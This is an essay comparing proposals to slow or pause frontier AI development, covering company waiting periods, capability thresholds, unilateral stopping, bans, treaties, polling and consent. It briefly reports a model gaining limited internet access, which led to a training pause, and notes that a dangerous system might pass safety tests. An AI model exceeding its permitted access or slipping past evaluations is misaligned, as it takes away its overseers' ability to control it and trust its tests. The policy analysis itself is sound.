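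Even these totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait delays progress by only 15 days, and a 14-day wait by about two. If the new model makes research five times as fast, the 90-day wait delays progress by 72 days. The rule would slow development only slightly at first, and much more once AI did most of the research.

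#### What critics of the plan want to know

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they cannot. The first reason would not apply to a pause that covered every country, so Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. Mowshowitz also wants him to explain why he thinks safety is achievable, and reports that embedded evaluators are not getting the full access companies promised.

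Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports other criticisms. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, says the plan would let companies come dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what Amodei describes.

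Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists cannot yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval". This is the most serious objection, because the waiting periods would end whether or not anyone had learned anything, and the thresholds depend on tests that a dangerous system might pass.

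### Limits set by the companies

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. They want to keep building more intelligent AI, but they write that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if it meant people losing control of what happens to them. In that case, they accept what would amount to permanent relinquishment.

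OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of the score on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities may emerge at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they would be. He wants companies to agree on a common limit and not pass it until they can monitor their models better.

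Perplexity is easy to track but makes a poor speed limit on its own. Companies test their models on different data, and the later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could obey the limit and move its effort to those stages. Pachocki recognises these problems and suggests combining several measures.

It is also unclear who would enforce the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could check the limits, but its members would be supervising themselves. Amodei would leave the decision to the law, because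 one company that ignored a voluntary rule could endanger everyone.

### Stopping alone

A leading developer can also use its lead to slow down without waiting for a law or an agreement. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its largest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. Anthropic would lose some sales but keep its lead, and the delay would need no enforcement.

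Actual pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said it had found and fixed several weaknesses during the pause. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from an earlier review and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

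Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander opposed it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it.

If one company stopped development, its rivals would catch up within months, so most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness of the danger. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up its main business because it thought the product might kill everyone. But the company might also lose its influence and customers to less careful rivals. No leading AI company has tried this, so both predictions are guesses.

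### Bans and treaties

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, Common Dreams reports. The ban on superintelligence would remain however safe the technology became. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally liable for what their systems do, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). An American law would bind only companies within US jurisdiction.

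In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. Scientists disagree so widely about the danger that a consensus might take decades to form, or never form.

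In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft agreement that shows what their treaty of unlimited duration might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computer operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Members would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a standard AI chip from 2022) and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue safely.

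A limit this low would leave a wide safety margin for improved methods, which let developers do more with less computing power. It would also require inspectors to track equipment that fits in a single room, so enforcement would be much more dangerous than in a short pause covering only the largest data centres.

| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long | What ends the delay | Who enforces it |
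|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow AI | Not set | Not set | Governments, through an international effort |
| Anthropic's own waits | Use of new models in capabilities research; training of its next model | 14 days; at least six weeks | The date; Anthropic's judgement of its own progress | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of new models to build their successors; models above capability thresholds | 60–90 days or more; no limit for thresholds | The date; matching improvements in safety | A government agency |
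| OpenAI's thresholds | Progress past agreed levels of capability | No set time | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI; superintelligence | Until federal rules exist; permanently | New rules; nothing | US government |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No set time | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | No set time, probably decades | Ability to continue safely | A coalition led by the United States and China |

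The proposals that set a date would end too soon if alignment takes decades. Most of the others would last until some condition is met. That could be long enough, but only if people agree on when it has been met. None of the proposals combines a measurable safety standard with someone who can enforce it worldwide.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September he promised never to "stifle" AI, though he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. His reason for speed is that the country with the best AI will have a decisive advantage over its rivals. This is a serious reason if the winner can control what it builds, but a country that can't would cause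 a catastrophe by coming first.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If companies already hold back models that fail their tests, there is less need to make everyone wait. Voluntary delays work for faults that a company can find and has a commercial reason to fix, such as a model that leaks customers' data. They work less well when the tests miss the fault, or when the company bears only a small part of the harm.

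The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue more generally in their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They point out that separate inventors have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and that societies in the Americas developed farming and cities without contact with Europe or Asia. On this view, nobody can choose a future in which AI only assists people, because full automation is more productive and someone will adopt it. The founders also expect full automation to bring enormous wealth and better medicine, so they want it sooner.

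Their examples are good evidence that useful technologies arrive eventually, so permanent relinquishment looks unlikely to last. But when two inventors make the same discovery within ten years of each other, that shows only that the discovery was coming, and in the main example the best wait for people alive today is about ten years. Even if nobody can prevent superintelligence, people might still decide whether it arrives before or after someone has learned to align it.

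#### What the United States and China have agreed

The most ambitious plans need China's participation. According to Alberto, China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation is easy to make because Amodei also supports chip controls, and to Beijing, a joint slowdown in which one side restricts the other's chip supply looks much like a plan to stay ahead.

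The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that term to "AI", which is the term the Chinese statement uses (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The name therefore doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

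Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the plan at a summit on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A hotline would not slow AI development, but it could still prevent a war if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government had to show that it had not ordered an attack.

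### Whether humanity has to agree

In these proposals, a company, an agency or a group of governments usually decides. Häggström thinks a risk to everyone's life needs wider approval. He considers "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum, and doesn't ask for unanimous consent because that would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same principle to the people a launch is supposed to save. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families either.

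*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, compares launching AGI without people's consent to drugging a short-sighted stranger and correcting his eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation succeeds, the surgeon has taken away the stranger's right to choose. The writer thinks even aligned AI needs consent, because it would spread its makers' values. Suppose that each of the world's eight billion people, one at a time, learned what a launch would do and could shoot the person about to press the button without being punished. The writer guesses that one of the first hundred would shoot.

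A commenter replied that, by the same argument, industrialisation was wrong because it changed everyone's life without a vote, even though it left most people much better off. The commenter wants people to be free to build and sell new technology as long as they obey the law. This is a good answer to the complaint about values, since many inventions have destroyed old ways of life, but it doesn't address the complaint about extinction, because opening a cotton mill in 1800 didn't carry a substantial risk of killing everyone.

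The harder objection is that delay also kills people who have not agreed to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A worldwide ban would also bind people who want to take the risk. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default, so only a launch needs permission. The distinction between harming people and failing to help them supports this default, but a government that forces others to wait is also acting, and it owes dying patients a justification. A majority vote can't remove the wrong done to the losing side, but it is fairer than letting a few executives decide for everyone.

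The result of a vote would depend on the choices offered. If the only options were launching now at a 50% risk or never launching, Bostrom's simplest model implies that most people would live longer on average with a launch. If people could choose a date, most should want to wait. In the main example, someone with 55 years left should want to launch after about 12 years, at a 14% risk, and anyone with less time should want it sooner. Roughly two-thirds of the world's people are over 20, and most of them have less than 55 years left. If everyone accepted Bostrom's numbers and cared only about living longer, about two-thirds of humanity would therefore agree to a launch after 12 years. That is less than three years after the best date on average.

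Requiring a majority would then cause little extra delay. In reality, people disagree about the risk, and many care about their grandchildren or humanity's survival. Someone with decades left to live who thinks the launch risk will still be 60% after 12 years, but falling quickly, would vote to wait longer. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival might vote the same way even if they were dying.

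#### What polls have found

Polls show that Americans prefer caution to speed. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 US adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn, a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

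The wording of the questions limits what these results show. Someone could choose Gallup's first option because they want companies to protect their personal data, without wanting a pause. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't show how many would support giving it up permanently. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason to check its result against other pollsters' results. Neither question mentioned that slower AI development might delay cures.

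A global majority would also have to include many people who see AI differently from Americans. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Pew did not ask whether people would risk their lives on superintelligence. But with so few mainly excited about the AI they already have, Häggström's majority would probably be hard to win soon.
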